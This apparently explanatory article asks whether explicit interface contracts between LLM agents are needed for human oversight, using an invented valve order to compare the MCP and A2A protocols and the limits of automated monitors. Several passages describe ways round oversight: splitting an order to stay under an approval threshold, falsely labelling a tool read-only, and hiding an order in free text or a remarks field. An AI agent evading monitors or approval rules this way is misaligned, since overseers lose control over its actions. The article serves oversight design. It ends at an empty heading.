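# Are explicit interface contracts between AI agents needed for human oversight?

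## What is an interface contract, and what is left when agents do without one?

An interface contract between AI agents is a machine-readable statement, fixed before the exchange, of what messages two agents may send each other and what each must guarantee. Programmers have long written such contracts for ordinary software, which tends to fail outright when a message arrives in an unexpected form. Agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, can take a request in plain sentences and infer from context what the sender probably meant, so two of them can work together without a contract. People disagree about how much this hinders those who have to supervise the agents.

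### Agents, and why they delegate

An AI agent acts to pursue a goal, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "secretary agent" that handles a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, books meetings and passes difficult items to her, handling dozens of items an hour.

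Agents delegate to other agents for much the same reasons people do: a large job can be split into parts, and another agent has the skill, data or stock needed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from simply dividing a task, because delegation also transfers some authority and responsibility, and somebody has to answer for the result. The receiving agent may be a subordinate in the same system or an equal that belongs to another company, and it may delegate in turn. Tomašev and colleagues worry about chains in which A instructs B and B instructs C. Today's models comply with requests that don't trigger a safety rule, so a small misreading at the first link can pass down the whole chain without any agent questioning it.

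### An order for valves

In an invented example, a manufacturer's buying agent wants 400 valves from a supplier's agent at €14 each, for a total of €5,600. The manufacturer's rules require a person to approve any order above €5,000. The buying agent might write the order in free text, meaning ordinary language with no declared form: "Same as last month but double it, and stay under the usual limit."

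A sales clerk who had handled last month's order would probably know what to do. The supplier's agent has to look up that order, find 200 valves at €14, decide that "it" means the quantity, and then decide what "the usual limit" is. If the limit is the €5,000 above which the manufacturer requires a signature, the request contradicts itself, because 400 valves come to €5,600. The agent could ship 357 valves for €4,998, or cut the price to just under €12.50. It could book two orders of 200 at €2,800 each, which keeps each order under the limit but defeats the rule. Or it could take the limit to be the manufacturer's credit line and ship all 400. The sentence allows all these readings, and nothing in it shows whether a person approved the purchase.

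The same order as a typed message, one whose content follows a declared schema, looks like this:

```
{
  "item": "ball valve DN25",
  "quantity": 400,
  "unit_price": 14.00,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "approval_number": "A-2291"
}
```

The schema is the part of the contract that lists the fields, their types, and which ones the sender must fill in. The two companies agreed on it earlier and keep it in a separate file. A simple program can multiply 400 by 14, check whether the result is above 5,000, and confirm that the approval field is not empty. The buying agent may still be an LLM, and it may have worked out the five values from a purchasing manager's hasty email. In that case, the guessing happens on the manufacturer's side, before the order is sent.

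### Delivered, parsed, understood

Two agents can exchange a message and still fail to understand each other. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, distinguishes three layers at which an exchange can succeed or fail and gives a test question for each.

The communication layer covers whether the agents can send and receive messages reliably. Many systems resend a message until they get an acknowledgement, so an order for 400 valves can arrive twice, and a supplier's system that does not discard duplicates will ship 800. The syntactic layer covers whether each side uses a language the other can parse. The typical fault here is a quantity written as "four hundred" where the receiving program expects a number. The semantic layer covers whether both sides mean the same thing. If the supplier sells valves in boxes of ten, its system can receive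 an order for 400 once, parse it correctly, and still ship 400 boxes, or 4,000 valves.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the last layer with the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". It arrives and parses correctly but doesn't specify whether the passenger is going to Illinois or Massachusetts. A human travel agent would ask. The supplier's agent could too ("Which limit?"), and this ability to clear up misunderstandings is a real advantage of free text. But the survey found that most protocols have no built-in mechanism for such questions, so it is up to each developer to make an agent ask. Even then, an agent won't ask if it doesn't notice the ambiguity.

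### The range from free text to ontology

Between the one-line order and a fully specified one lie several intermediate forms, and real systems mix them.

When agents communicate in free text, only the words are fixed. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) write in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that natural language gives agent interactions unprecedented flexibility, but also brings back the ambiguity that the formal agent languages of earlier decades were meant to prevent.

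The next form puts the free text in a standard envelope, which holds details such as the sender, the task number and the status. Google Cloud's *Message*, a page of developer documentation, describes an envelope with identifiers for the message, the conversation and the task, a role, a list of content parts, and room for metadata. A supervisor can now tell which messages belong to the valve order and which way each one went. The sentence about the usual limit goes into the content list unchanged. Standards such as Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent delegate tasks to another, supply envelopes of roughly this kind.

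An envelope can also hold a declared status, which removes some guesswork. Rajagopal, Mendes and Rabinovich (2025), in *From Black Box to Data Contract*, compare three things an agent might write: that it thinks a matter "might need escalation", that it would "suggest considering escalation", and that it has finished and wonders whether to escalate. They read these as blocked, optional and done, but a program routing the work must infer this from tone. Their proposed format, UpFormat, adds a field with values such as "completed", "failed" and "needsHumanDecision". Ordinary code sets the field, and in their example any answer with a confidence below 0.5 goes to a person, even if the model reports that it can proceed. The confidence figure still comes from the model, though, and they concede that the same prompt may give 0.45 on one run and 0.52 on the next. At their threshold, the first answer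 goes to a person and the second may not.

An interface contract for the content begins with a declared schema, which gives the content itself a form, so programs can find the quantity without interpreting anything. *EAIR* (2026) gives some idea of what happens without one. It had an AI agent write audit reports on 100 records of other agents' work. When the agent was given only a short free-text prompt, 20 reports had no decision section that a machine could recognise, and 55 did not identify the steps they discussed. This arm of the test also took away the agent's tools and a validation check, so the omissions cannot all be attributed to the missing schema, and an audit report differs from an order. Still, one would expect such omissions when no field has to be filled in.

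A schema specifies the form of values, but not whether they are true or what they refer to. "A-2291" has the right form for an approval number even if nobody approved anything. Schemas can also go out of date, and Yuan and colleagues describe fields whose type changes unnoticed, such as a user number that turns from an integer into text. If nothing enforces the schema, an LLM that receives the altered value may reinterpret it, which makes the original fault hard to find.

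Preconditions and postconditions deal with part of this. A precondition is what the caller must ensure before making a request; here, an order above €5,000 must cite an approval that exists in the manufacturer's records. A postcondition is what the agent carrying out the request must ensure afterwards, for instance that 400 valves ship at €14 or that the buyer receives a notice of failure. These conditions require very little extra computing. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) measured a task message at 972 bytes without a contract and 1,497 bytes with one, and checking the deadline and budget took 0.45 microseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a language model's reply. Those figures leave out the hours people spend agreeing on the conditions, which is probably most of the work.

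A shared ontology, at the far end of the range, is a formal definition of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. It can specify whether "quantity" counts valves or boxes, and whether the unit price includes tax. Yuan and colleagues mention "high-risk" and "non-performing loan" as terms that two agents may apply differently to the same facts without a common definition. The agents must still apply the ontology's definitions correctly and infer anything it leaves undefined.

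These forms do not always build on one another. Yuan and colleagues put schemas in the syntactic layer and both conditions and shared vocabularies in the semantic layer, but a company could adopt a shared vocabulary without writing any preconditions. A strict form can also leave room for ambiguity. If the schema for valve orders includes an optional "remarks" field, the buying agent can write "stay under the usual limit" there, and the supplier's agent must again guess what that means.

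### What human oversight consists of

Some definitions of human oversight are broader than others. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) centre theirs on people who monitor an AI system and intervene when a risk calls for it. That definition suits a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient better than it suits someone overseeing agents. Baum and colleagues point out that a person who approves every step of the secretary agent's work loses the benefit of having the agent, while a person who looks only at overall patterns will notice some harms too late. They would have people do much of the work before and after the run, by setting rules and escalation conditions in advance and inspecting logs afterwards. They build on Sheridan's older account of how people supervise automated machinery, which gave the supervisor five functions: planning, teaching,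 monitoring, intervening and learning.

Human oversight of agents that trade with one another can be divided into four jobs: setting rules, watching and stopping the agents, reconstructing what happened, and assigning responsibility. Each has a counterpart in the companion report on agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

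Setting rules means deciding beforehand what the agents may do. The €5,000 threshold is such a rule. The Consensus recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task needs and requiring human approval at defined points.

Watching and stopping means catching the valve order before it is carried out. Because agents work so fast, this will often be done by a monitor, a program that reads messages or actions and allows, blocks or flags them on a person's behalf. The Consensus calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, through controls the agent cannot tamper with.

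Reconstruction comes later, when an auditor asks why 400 valves arrived and who agreed to it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise counts review after the fact as a form of oversight, alongside real-time and continuous monitoring. The Consensus adds that a record may be complete enough to rebuild the sequence of events even if its readers can't understand it, a distinction that matters a good deal for free text.

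Assigning responsibility requires knowing, in the words of the Consensus, "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets the rules must answer for the outcome even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. That seems fair only if the precautions could have worked. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a warning from a legal analysis that the overseer could become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that no one in that position could realistically have prevented.

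### Two senses of "needed"

The claim that these jobs need interface contracts could mean that people cannot do them otherwise. Rajagopal and colleagues come close to saying this when they call explicit protocols "essential infrastructure" for accountable AI collaboration. All three work for Upwork, the company behind the format, and they leave the comparison with ordinary systems to future work. Baum and colleagues offer a better argument. Businesses have always supervised employees who sent each other loosely worded notes, but a manager could rely on shared training and unspoken knowledge of the firm, and could ask a subordinate whether the point had got across. A manager can't reliably do any of this with an AI agent, so the reasons behind an instruction have to be explicit in advance, in a form that people can later inspect. However, this argument concerns what a person tells an agent,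 and "explicit" could mean a carefully written paragraph as easily as a schema. A single free-text system that people demonstrably oversee well would also refute the general claim that these jobs are impossible without interface contracts.

The weaker meaning is that oversight without contracts is possible but worse or more expensive. A single example can't settle that, so we need to compare the same agents on the same tasks, with and without the contract, and count the errors people miss and the hours they spend. Expense deserves as much attention as accuracy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that even where effective oversight is possible, it can cost enough to undermine the point of deploying autonomous agents, and a company in that position has a reason to oversee less.

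The answer may also differ by job, since one might need only a schema while another needs preconditions or shared definitions. We therefore need to know, for each of the four jobs, whether people can do it at all when agents exchange free text and, if they can, how much a contract would improve accuracy or save money, and how detailed it would have to be.

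## What do current agent protocols actually specify?

The two main standards for connecting agents differ in how much of an interface contract they require. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an AI application call tools such as databases or ordering systems, and it requires every tool to have a schema for the requests it accepts. A2A, which Google introduced in 2025 for delegation between agents, specifies the structure around each message's content in detail, but two agents can comply fully while exchanging only free text.

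### MCP: a schema for every tool

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server offers tools, and a client, usually an application built around a language model, calls them. The client first requests a list of the server's tools. According to *Tools*, a section of the 28 July 2026 MCP specification, each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema. The server may add an output schema and annotations.

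The schemas use JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing data in JSON, the format with braces and named fields that the typed valve order was in. If the supplier offered its ordering system as an MCP tool, the entry might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "place_order",
  "description": "Orders valves from stock",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "item": { "type": "string" },
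      "quantity": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Number of single valves, not boxes",
        "x-mcp-header": "Quantity"
      },
      "unit_price": { "type": "number" },
      "currency": { "type": "string" },
      "approval_number": {
        "type": "string",
        "x-mcp-header": "Approval"
      }
    },
    "required": ["item", "quantity", "unit_price", "currency"],
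    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The buying agent would then place the order with the call below, shown here without a short block of required metadata about protocol versions and the client's capabilities.

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "place_order",
    "arguments": {
      "item": "ball valve DN25",
      "quantity": 400,
      "unit_price": 14.00,
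      "currency": "EUR",
      "approval_number": "A-2291"
    }
  }
}
```

The server must validate all inputs, so it rejects a quantity written as "four hundred" instead of 400. It returns a text error, which the client should pass to the language model so that the model can correct the value and try again. Unless someone records the failed calls, an agent can get an order wrong several times in a few seconds without anyone knowing.

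An output schema describes what the tool sends back, for example an order number and a delivery date. The server doesn't have to provide one, but if it does, its structured results must conform to it, and clients *should* check that they do. In specifications of this kind, "must" marks an obligation and "should" marks a recommendation that developers can depart from for a good reason, so a client that never checks can still comply. The provisions on human approval are also recommendations. There should always be a person who can refuse a tool call, and the client should show that person the inputs before sending them.

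MCP requires every tool to have an input schema, but leaves each tool's developer to decide whether the schema specifies anything useful. For example, `{ "type": "object" }` is a valid schema that accepts any set of fields. The supplier could publish `place_order` with that schema, or with a single text field named "request", and the buying agent could then send its order as free text in a valid call.

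The July version loosened the rules further. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, which compares it with the November 2025 version, schemas may now use any keyword in the 2020 edition of JSON Schema, and a structured result may be any JSON value. The first change also allows stricter schemas. The 2020 edition has "if" and "then" keywords, so the supplier could add a "total" field and require an approval number whenever the total exceeds 5,000. But JSON Schema can't multiply two fields, so another program would still have to check that the total is 400 times €14.

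Annotations describe how a tool behaves, for instance that it only reads data. Clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In the valve order, a careless or dishonest supplier could label `place_order` as read-only, and a monitor that automatically approves read-only calls would let the purchase go ahead. The schema comes from the same supplier, but a monitor can check every message against it. The monitor can't check a "read-only" label this way, because the message doesn't show whether the tool changes data.

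### Letting intermediaries read selected values

Between the manufacturer and the supplier there may be machines that belong to neither agent, such as a company proxy or a firewall. A web request consists of headers, which are short labelled lines at the top, and a body with the content. Intermediaries can read headers cheaply, whereas reading the body means parsing it. The July version of MCP lets a server mark chosen parameters with `x-mcp-header`, as the definition above does for the quantity and the approval number. The client then copies those values into headers, next to the headers for the method and the tool's name:

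```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: place_order
Mcp-Param-Quantity: 400
Mcp-Param-Approval: A-2291
```

A proxy at the manufacturer could now use a rule of one or two lines to hold back any order for more than 300 valves that has no approval header. This is probably the change in the July version that helps a monitor most. But headers can carry only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values. The unit price of 14.00 has the type "number", which the rules exclude, so the proxy can't work out from the headers that an order for 400 valves comes to €5,600. The supplier could get round this by giving the price as 1,400 cents, which the proxy could multiply by 400 to get 560,000 cents.

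However, the supplier has to choose to do that, because the server's developer decides which parameters to mark, even though the €5,000 rule is the manufacturer's. The Model Context Protocol also advises developers not to mark sensitive values, since every intermediary can see marked values, and a cautious supplier might treat approval numbers as sensitive. Clients that run a tool on the same computer, without a web connection, may ignore the markings.

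The July version of MCP documents a convention for passing trace identifiers with each request. If every system passes them on, an auditor can follow the valve order from the purchasing manager's email to the supplier's stock system. The same version deprecates its built-in logging feature in favor of general-purpose logging tools, so the quality of the record will depend on what each company installs.

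### A2A: a detailed envelope

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is written for agents that work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. An outsider who wants to know what happened between them therefore has little evidence beyond their messages and what each agent publishes about itself.

An A2A agent describes itself in a file called an Agent Card, which lists its skills. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference for version 1 of the protocol, gives the full contents of a skill entry:

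| Field | Content | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | A unique identifier | Yes |
| `name` | A name for people to read | Yes |
| `description` | A detailed description in words | Yes |
| `tags` | Keywords | Yes |
| `examples` | Sample prompts or scenarios | No |
| `input_modes` | Media types the skill accepts | No |
| `output_modes` | Media types the skill returns | No |
| `security_requirements` | How a caller must identify itself | No |

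An A2A skill entry has no field for a schema. The supplier can write that its agent "takes orders for industrial valves" and give "Order 200 ball valves at last month's price" as an example, but a buyer can't learn from this entry that the agent expects a whole number called "quantity". A program could build a valid order from an MCP tool list, but with an A2A skill entry, the buyer's language model has to read the description and work out what to send.

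Media types come closest to an interface contract. A media type identifies content as plain text, JSON, a PNG image and so on. A supplier's agent that accepts only JSON can refuse a plain sentence, and the specification defines an error for that case. But the agent would have no grounds in the protocol for refusing `{"wish": "the usual"}`, which is also JSON.

Version 1.0, the latest release, keeps this design. An A2A message consists of one or more parts, each holding text, a file, a link to a file, or structured data. Google Cloud defines the last of these as "Arbitrary structured data as a JSON value", so a valve order and the number 7 are both valid. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* lists the project's next plans as an interoperability specification, work on registries, more testing and tooling, and advice on security and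 deployment. The interoperability specification could conceivably cover content schemas, but the list doesn't mention them.

The A2A specification includes an example in which a client asks for its open IT tickets and requests the answer in a particular form. The client puts a schema with fields for the ticket number and description in the message's metadata, which is a free-form map for extra information. The remote agent replies with a text part containing JSON that matches the schema. However, A2A does not require the agent to follow a schema sent this way, so a reply in ordinary sentences would also have been a valid message.

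### What the envelope gives an overseer

A2A standardises a good deal outside the content of messages. It defines a message's identifiers and role, as well as eight states that a task can be in: submitted, working, completed, failed, canceled, rejected, waiting for input, or waiting for authorisation. So a dashboard can count stuck tasks without interpreting natural language.

The two waiting states matter most for oversight. If the buyer's "usual limit" is unclear, the supplier's agent can set the task to "waiting for input" and ask. If the agent needs permission, such as a person's approval before a destructive action, it can set the task to "waiting for authorisation". It must then attach a message explaining what it needs, unless the two sides have arranged this separately. A program can therefore detect that approval is needed, but a person or another language model has to read the message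 to find out what needs approving. The supplier's agent also decides when to request authorisation, and it would not normally have information about the manufacturer's internal €5,000 threshold.

Several other provisions guarantee less than an overseer might expect. A client can ask to cancel a task, but the specification does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed. Agents may use message identifiers to discard duplicates, but they don't have to, so if an order message is repeated, the supplier can still ship the order twice. The remote agent also decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and it may leave out passing remarks and anything the agents said before the task formally began. An exchange about what "the usual limit" meant could easily happen before then. A manufacturer that expects to be audited should therefore keep its own complete record.

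Agent Cards can carry digital signatures, which let the buyer check that the card comes from whoever holds the supplier's key and that nobody has altered it since. Signing is optional and covers only the card, so a company that wants each message signed needs an extension.

Even a fixed message envelope takes some effort to keep consistent. Version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol requires task states in the form `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED`, but one example in the specification still uses `submitted`, the style of earlier versions, which a strict parser would reject.

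### The valve order in A2A

In free text, the order is a valid A2A message:

```
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-0417",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Same as last month but double it, and stay under the usual limit." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The buying agent could also put the five values from the MCP call into a data part:

```
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-0418",
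    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {
        "mediaType": "application/json",
        "data": {
          "item": "ball valve DN25",
          "quantity": 400,
          "unit_price": 14.00,
          "currency": "EUR",
          "approval_number": "A-2291"
        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The second message looks typed, but it is typed only if the two companies have declared a schema elsewhere. A2A would still accept the message if the buying agent changed the field name to "qty" or "number_of_valves".

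Suppose a third party wants to check the order. It could be a gateway that carries the manufacturer's traffic, or an auditor with copies of the messages. (Someone listening on the network could not read the messages, because A2A requires encrypted connections in production.) The third party knows the published standards, the tool's schema and the manufacturer's €5,000 rule.

| Can the third party check that... | MCP call | A2A, data part | A2A, free text |
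|---|---|---|---|
| the envelope is well formed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the quantity is a whole number? | Yes, against the tool's schema | Only by guessing which field is the quantity | No |
| an order above €5,000 cites an approval? | Yes, by multiplying two fields | Only by guessing the field names | No |
| "400" means valves and not boxes? | No, the schema explains this in words only | No | No |
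| a person really issued A-2291? | Only with the manufacturer's records | Only with the manufacturer's records | There is no number to look up |

A monitor that guesses what "quantity" means, as in the middle column, is inferring meaning from context just as the agents do, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes even when the meaning seems obvious. The "No" in the last column applies to an ordinary program, though a monitor built on a language model could read the sentence and assess it.

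Companies can already buy checks of the first kind. *A2A v1 Schema Validation Policy* (2026) describes an add-on for a commercial gateway that verifies whether requests comply with the A2A 1.0 specification. Because the specification allows any text, a gateway that checks only for compliance would pass the order about "the usual limit".

### Making a schema compulsory in A2A

Anyone can add what A2A's core leaves out by writing an extension, giving it a permanent identifier and publishing its rules. An agent can then list the extension on its Agent Card. One kind, the profile extension, narrows what a message may contain. The A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A* gives the example of requiring every message to use data parts that follow a specific schema, which is what the valve order needs. An earlier version of that guide, *Extensions*, describes a hypothetical healthcare extension that requires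 agents to encrypt patient information and send it in the format set by FHIR, a standard for medical records.

The card can mark an extension as required. If a client then sends a request without declaring support for the extension, the agent must refuse it with a specific error. If the client declares support but sends a badly formed order, the guide states only that the agent *should* reject it. The protocol is therefore stricter about declaring support for the schema than about following it, although a supplier that required an extension would presumably check the orders it received.

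The guide also discourages wide use of the flag, because a required extension shuts out every client that doesn't support it. The A2A Protocol reserves the flag for extensions that are fundamental to an agent's function or security. Other extensions stay inactive until a client asks for them. Extensions also can't add fields to the protocol's basic structures, so they can't give the skill entry its missing schema field. The schema has to go into the extension's own documentation, which has no fixed format, and a monitor may need a developer to read that documentation before it can check anything.

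### What the surveys count

Two surveys from 2026 compare a wider range of protocols, and on a quick reading both suggest that schemas are nearly universal. Yuan and colleagues rated 18 protocols on nine features, mainly from the official specifications. They found explicit support for schemas in at least 12, partial support in at least four others, and no support in CrowdES.

The protocols with explicit support include A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, and the Agent Protocol from the company AGI, Inc. A2A's messages need no content schema. In IBM's protocol, according to the survey, agents often use natural language inside the message parts. The Agent Protocol defines how an agent reports tasks and steps, but the task itself is largely a description in words. All three earn the rating because they define a uniform envelope. That is reasonable to record in a survey of protocol design,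 but it means we can infer little from the figure of 12 about how many protocols would force the buying agent to name a quantity.

Yuan and colleagues rate A2A, Agora and PXP as having explicit support for clarifying questions, and MCP as having none. The rating for MCP now looks too harsh, because the July version lets a server answer a call by asking for missing input and attach a small schema for the reply.

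*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols with working implementations by how flexible their schemas are. It classes two as having a single fixed schema. Five, including MCP and A2A, support several schemas that developers define in advance. The remaining two, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), let agents negotiate a format while they are running. The paper combines the last two groups when it reports that seven of the nine "permit" multiple schemas.

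The class describes how many formats a protocol permits, so it includes both MCP, which requires a schema for every tool, and A2A, which requires none for any message. The definition of a schema is also broad. Sander and colleagues give the example of an agent that accepts a single text input with a maximum length, and by that standard the sentence about the usual limit has a schema.

Suppose someone oversees a purchasing agent that deals with fifty suppliers. If the protocol only permits schemas, some suppliers will publish one and some won't. The monitor then needs a second method for checking free-text orders, and the overseer has to track which suppliers publish schemas. If the protocol requires a schema, the monitor can block any order that lacks one. But this isn't enough, because MCP requires a schema and one that accepts everything satisfies the requirement. To be useful, the rule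 would have to specify which fields an order must contain, and a general-purpose protocol can hardly do that for every trade.

Sander and colleagues also report a widespread lack of compliance checks and policy enforcement across all nine protocols. The manufacturer's own monitor therefore has to enforce a rule such as "a person approves orders above €5,000", even when the order arrives in a well-typed message.

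### Protocols that specify more

Some protocols specify more. According to Yuan and colleagues, ANP has each agent advertise the actions that others can call, with input and output schemas for each action and a policy on human authorisation. A buyer could then see in advance what form an order must take and whether a person has to approve it.

Payment protocols go further still, probably because somebody has to bear the loss if an agent buys the wrong thing. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is available as an A2A extension. Every agent that supports it must take on at least one defined role in the transaction and state that role on its Agent Card, following a published JSON schema. The protocol's central object is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a buyer has authorised.

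A signed mandate would give the supplier evidence of approval that a bare number such as "A-2291" can't provide. If the approval were a mandate for 400 valves at €14, signed with the purchasing manager's key, the supplier could verify the signature and compare the terms with the order, and an auditor could do the same a year later. The signature wouldn't show that the manager had read the terms before signing.

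AP2 is still young, and its A2A extension is still labeled "alpha". The project's roadmap describes version 0.1, from September 2025, as covering credit and debit cards and purchases where a person is present, with defined data formats meant to support accountability. As described, that version would not have covered an agent ordering valves unattended and paying by bank transfer. *Structured Data Schema Interaction* (Zhou and Peng, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes more general schemas, with predefined fields for messages between agents, to complement A2A.

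### Who decides what goes in

MCP and A2A began at rival companies but now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) announced on 27 August that A2A had joined MCP there. It reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that companies use it in production in areas including supply chains, so an order between a manufacturer's agent and a supplier's agent is now a plausible case.

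The projects have a common owner but separate specifications, documents and plans. The core maintainers and working groups of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) produced the *MCP Roadmap* (2026), published the same month. A2A has a formal procedure for adopting official and experimental extensions, but anyone may publish an extension outside it. A trade association, a large buyer, or the two companies themselves would most likely have to write a schema for valve orders, and the supplier would then have to mark it as required on its card.

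## What can an overseer no longer do when meaning is inferred from context?

If the two companies never write a schema for valve orders, the supplier's agent may still fill most orders correctly. The manufacturer's overseers have a harder job than the agents, because they must apply fixed rules to thousands of messages they did not write. With that many messages, they have to rely mostly on an automated monitor.

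### What a monitor needs from a message

In mathematical terms, a monitor is a function. Its input is the history of messages so far, $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_n$, and its output for the latest message is "allow" or "block". It needs the history because an agent could otherwise get round the €5,000 rule by splitting the purchase into two orders of €2,800. A monitor can catch this by keeping a running total of the day's unapproved orders:

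```
at midnight:
    unapproved = 0

on order(quantity, unit_price, approval_number):
    total = quantity * unit_price
    if approval_number is present:      allow
    else if unapproved + total > 5000:  block
    else:  add total to unapproved, and allow
```

The first order raises the running total to €2,800 and goes through. The second would raise it to €5,600, so the monitor blocks it.

This works because the declared schema lets the program recognise an order and read its quantity and price. When the buying agent writes "Same as last month but double it, and stay under the usual limit", something must first decide whether this is an order, how many valves it is for and at what price. The program then applies the same rule to guesses. If each order is interpreted correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that a running total over ten orders contains no wrong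 guess is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. A wrong guess won't always change the verdict, but the overseer can't tell when it does.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce at all

Some rules are beyond any monitor, however clear the messages are. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which ones, for mechanisms that watch a program run step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Write $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ for "the run $\sigma$ is acceptable". A policy that such a mechanism can enforce has to meet three conditions:

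- The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
- Nothing that happens later can redeem a bad beginning. If $\hat{P}(\tau)$ is false for a partial run $\tau$, it is false for every continuation of $\tau$. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope of a later repair.
- Every bad run shows itself after a finite number of steps. If $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ is false, there is some $i$ for which the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$ are already unacceptable.

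Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. One example is "No order above €5,000 goes out without an approval number."

"The buying agent never reveals its maximum price" fails the first condition, because whether an offer of €14 gives away the maximum depends on what the agent would have offered if the maximum had been different, and the monitor sees only the actual offer. "Once we have paid, the supplier eventually ships" fails the third, since the valves could always arrive tomorrow. In a similar example from Schneider, about electronic commerce, a monitor can prevent a paid seller from doing anything except serve the customer, but can't make the seller serve. Adding a deadline of ten days turns the shipping rule into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because it can't stop time from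 passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined the result to cover actions that a monitor can see but not prevent. The manufacturer is in roughly this position with the supplier's warehouse. Monitors that can insert or suppress messages, as well as halt the program, can enforce somewhat more.

An interface contract removes none of these limits, but it does affect one of the theorem's requirements. Schneider's monitors apply tests to each step, such as "is this a message-send operation?", and these tests must be computable and always give an answer. A language model that sorts orders from other messages also meets that requirement, so the theorem covers free-text monitors too. But such a monitor enforces a policy against messages the model classifies as unapproved orders above €5,000, while the manufacturer's policy was about actual orders.

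Ordinary software has a version of this problem. Schneider points out that a rule against sending anything after reading a file holds only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including any "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. In free text, any sentence that conveys an order can place one. A schema limits orders to a single form, provided the supplier refuses orders in any other. If the supplier's agent also acts on a sentence in the "remarks" field, the monitor can still miss orders.

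### Testing a rule before the agents start

An overseer with a schema can test a rule before the agents exchange any messages. A program can confirm that the fields in the rule exist and hold numbers, then run the rule on randomly generated valid orders. The running-total rule above would fail such a test because it multiplies quantity by price and ignores the currency. An order for 400 valves at 12 British pounds each comes to 4,800 and passes, although it is worth more than €5,000. Schneider notes that rules written as automata also suit existing verification tools, which can sometimes prove that a rule has a property, whereas tests might miss an exception. Monitors are also easy to combine, so if the purchasing and legal departments each write one, running both enforces both policies.

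The overseer can't generate test messages from a list of valid free-text messages, because no such list exists. The overseer can instead collect sample messages and check how the monitor classifies them. If the monitor catches all of 300 sample violations, the overseer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of violations, but only among messages that resemble the samples. A new supplier may phrase its messages differently.

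A formal rule can still be wrong. Someone has to translate "a person approves large purchases" into fields and thresholds, and the currency mistake is typical of the errors people make doing this. A schema at least gives the overseer a chance to find the mistake before any money is at stake.

### Three readers of one sentence

A message between agents has a sender and a receiver, and under oversight it also has a monitor. Each works out the meaning from the context it happens to have. Here is one way they might read the valve order:

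| Reader | Context | Meaning of "the usual limit" | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying agent | An email from the purchasing manager | The €6,000 monthly budget for valves | €5,600 is within it |
| Supplier's agent | The manufacturer's customer account | A €20,000 credit line | Ship 400 valves |
| Monitor | The manufacturer's purchasing rules | The €5,000 approval threshold | The order will stay below it, so allow |

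All three readings are reasonable, and nobody has lied. Valves worth €5,600 ship without approval, and the monitor has treated the ambiguous phrase as evidence that the order complies with the rule.

Yuan and colleagues draw on the psychologist Herbert Clark's theory of common ground, which holds that communication depends on knowledge that both parties have and believe each other to have. Two agents that have traded for months may have much of this knowledge in their stored history, while a monitor that sees only today's messages mostly lacks it. The more knowledge two agents share, the more they can leave unsaid, so agents that work together efficiently may be especially hard to supervise.

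A more capable monitor may not solve this. It has to predict how the supplier's agent will read the sentence, and that depends on a customer account. The supplier may well keep that account private, and A2A does not require it to be shared. Rajagopal and colleagues warn more generally against using one language model to interpret another's output, because each layer of interpretation adds errors. They call the result an "uncertainty cascade" but don't measure it.

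The manufacturer could deal with much of the problem by requiring the supplier's agent to restate the order in declared fields before acting on it: 400 valves, €14 each, no approval number. The monitor would then check the supplier's agent's own reading of the order, and the agents could still negotiate beforehand in whatever language they liked. Readers could still disagree about whether the order meant valves or boxes, but they would have much less else to disagree about.

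The manufacturer could also ignore the messages and watch its own payments, since the bank's system records a €5,600 transfer as a typed event whatever the agents wrote to each other. This is a serious objection to putting contracts on messages at all, and it holds wherever the harmful step passes through a system the overseer controls. In the valve order, though, payment may come weeks after delivery, when the manufacturer already owes the money.

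### False alarms

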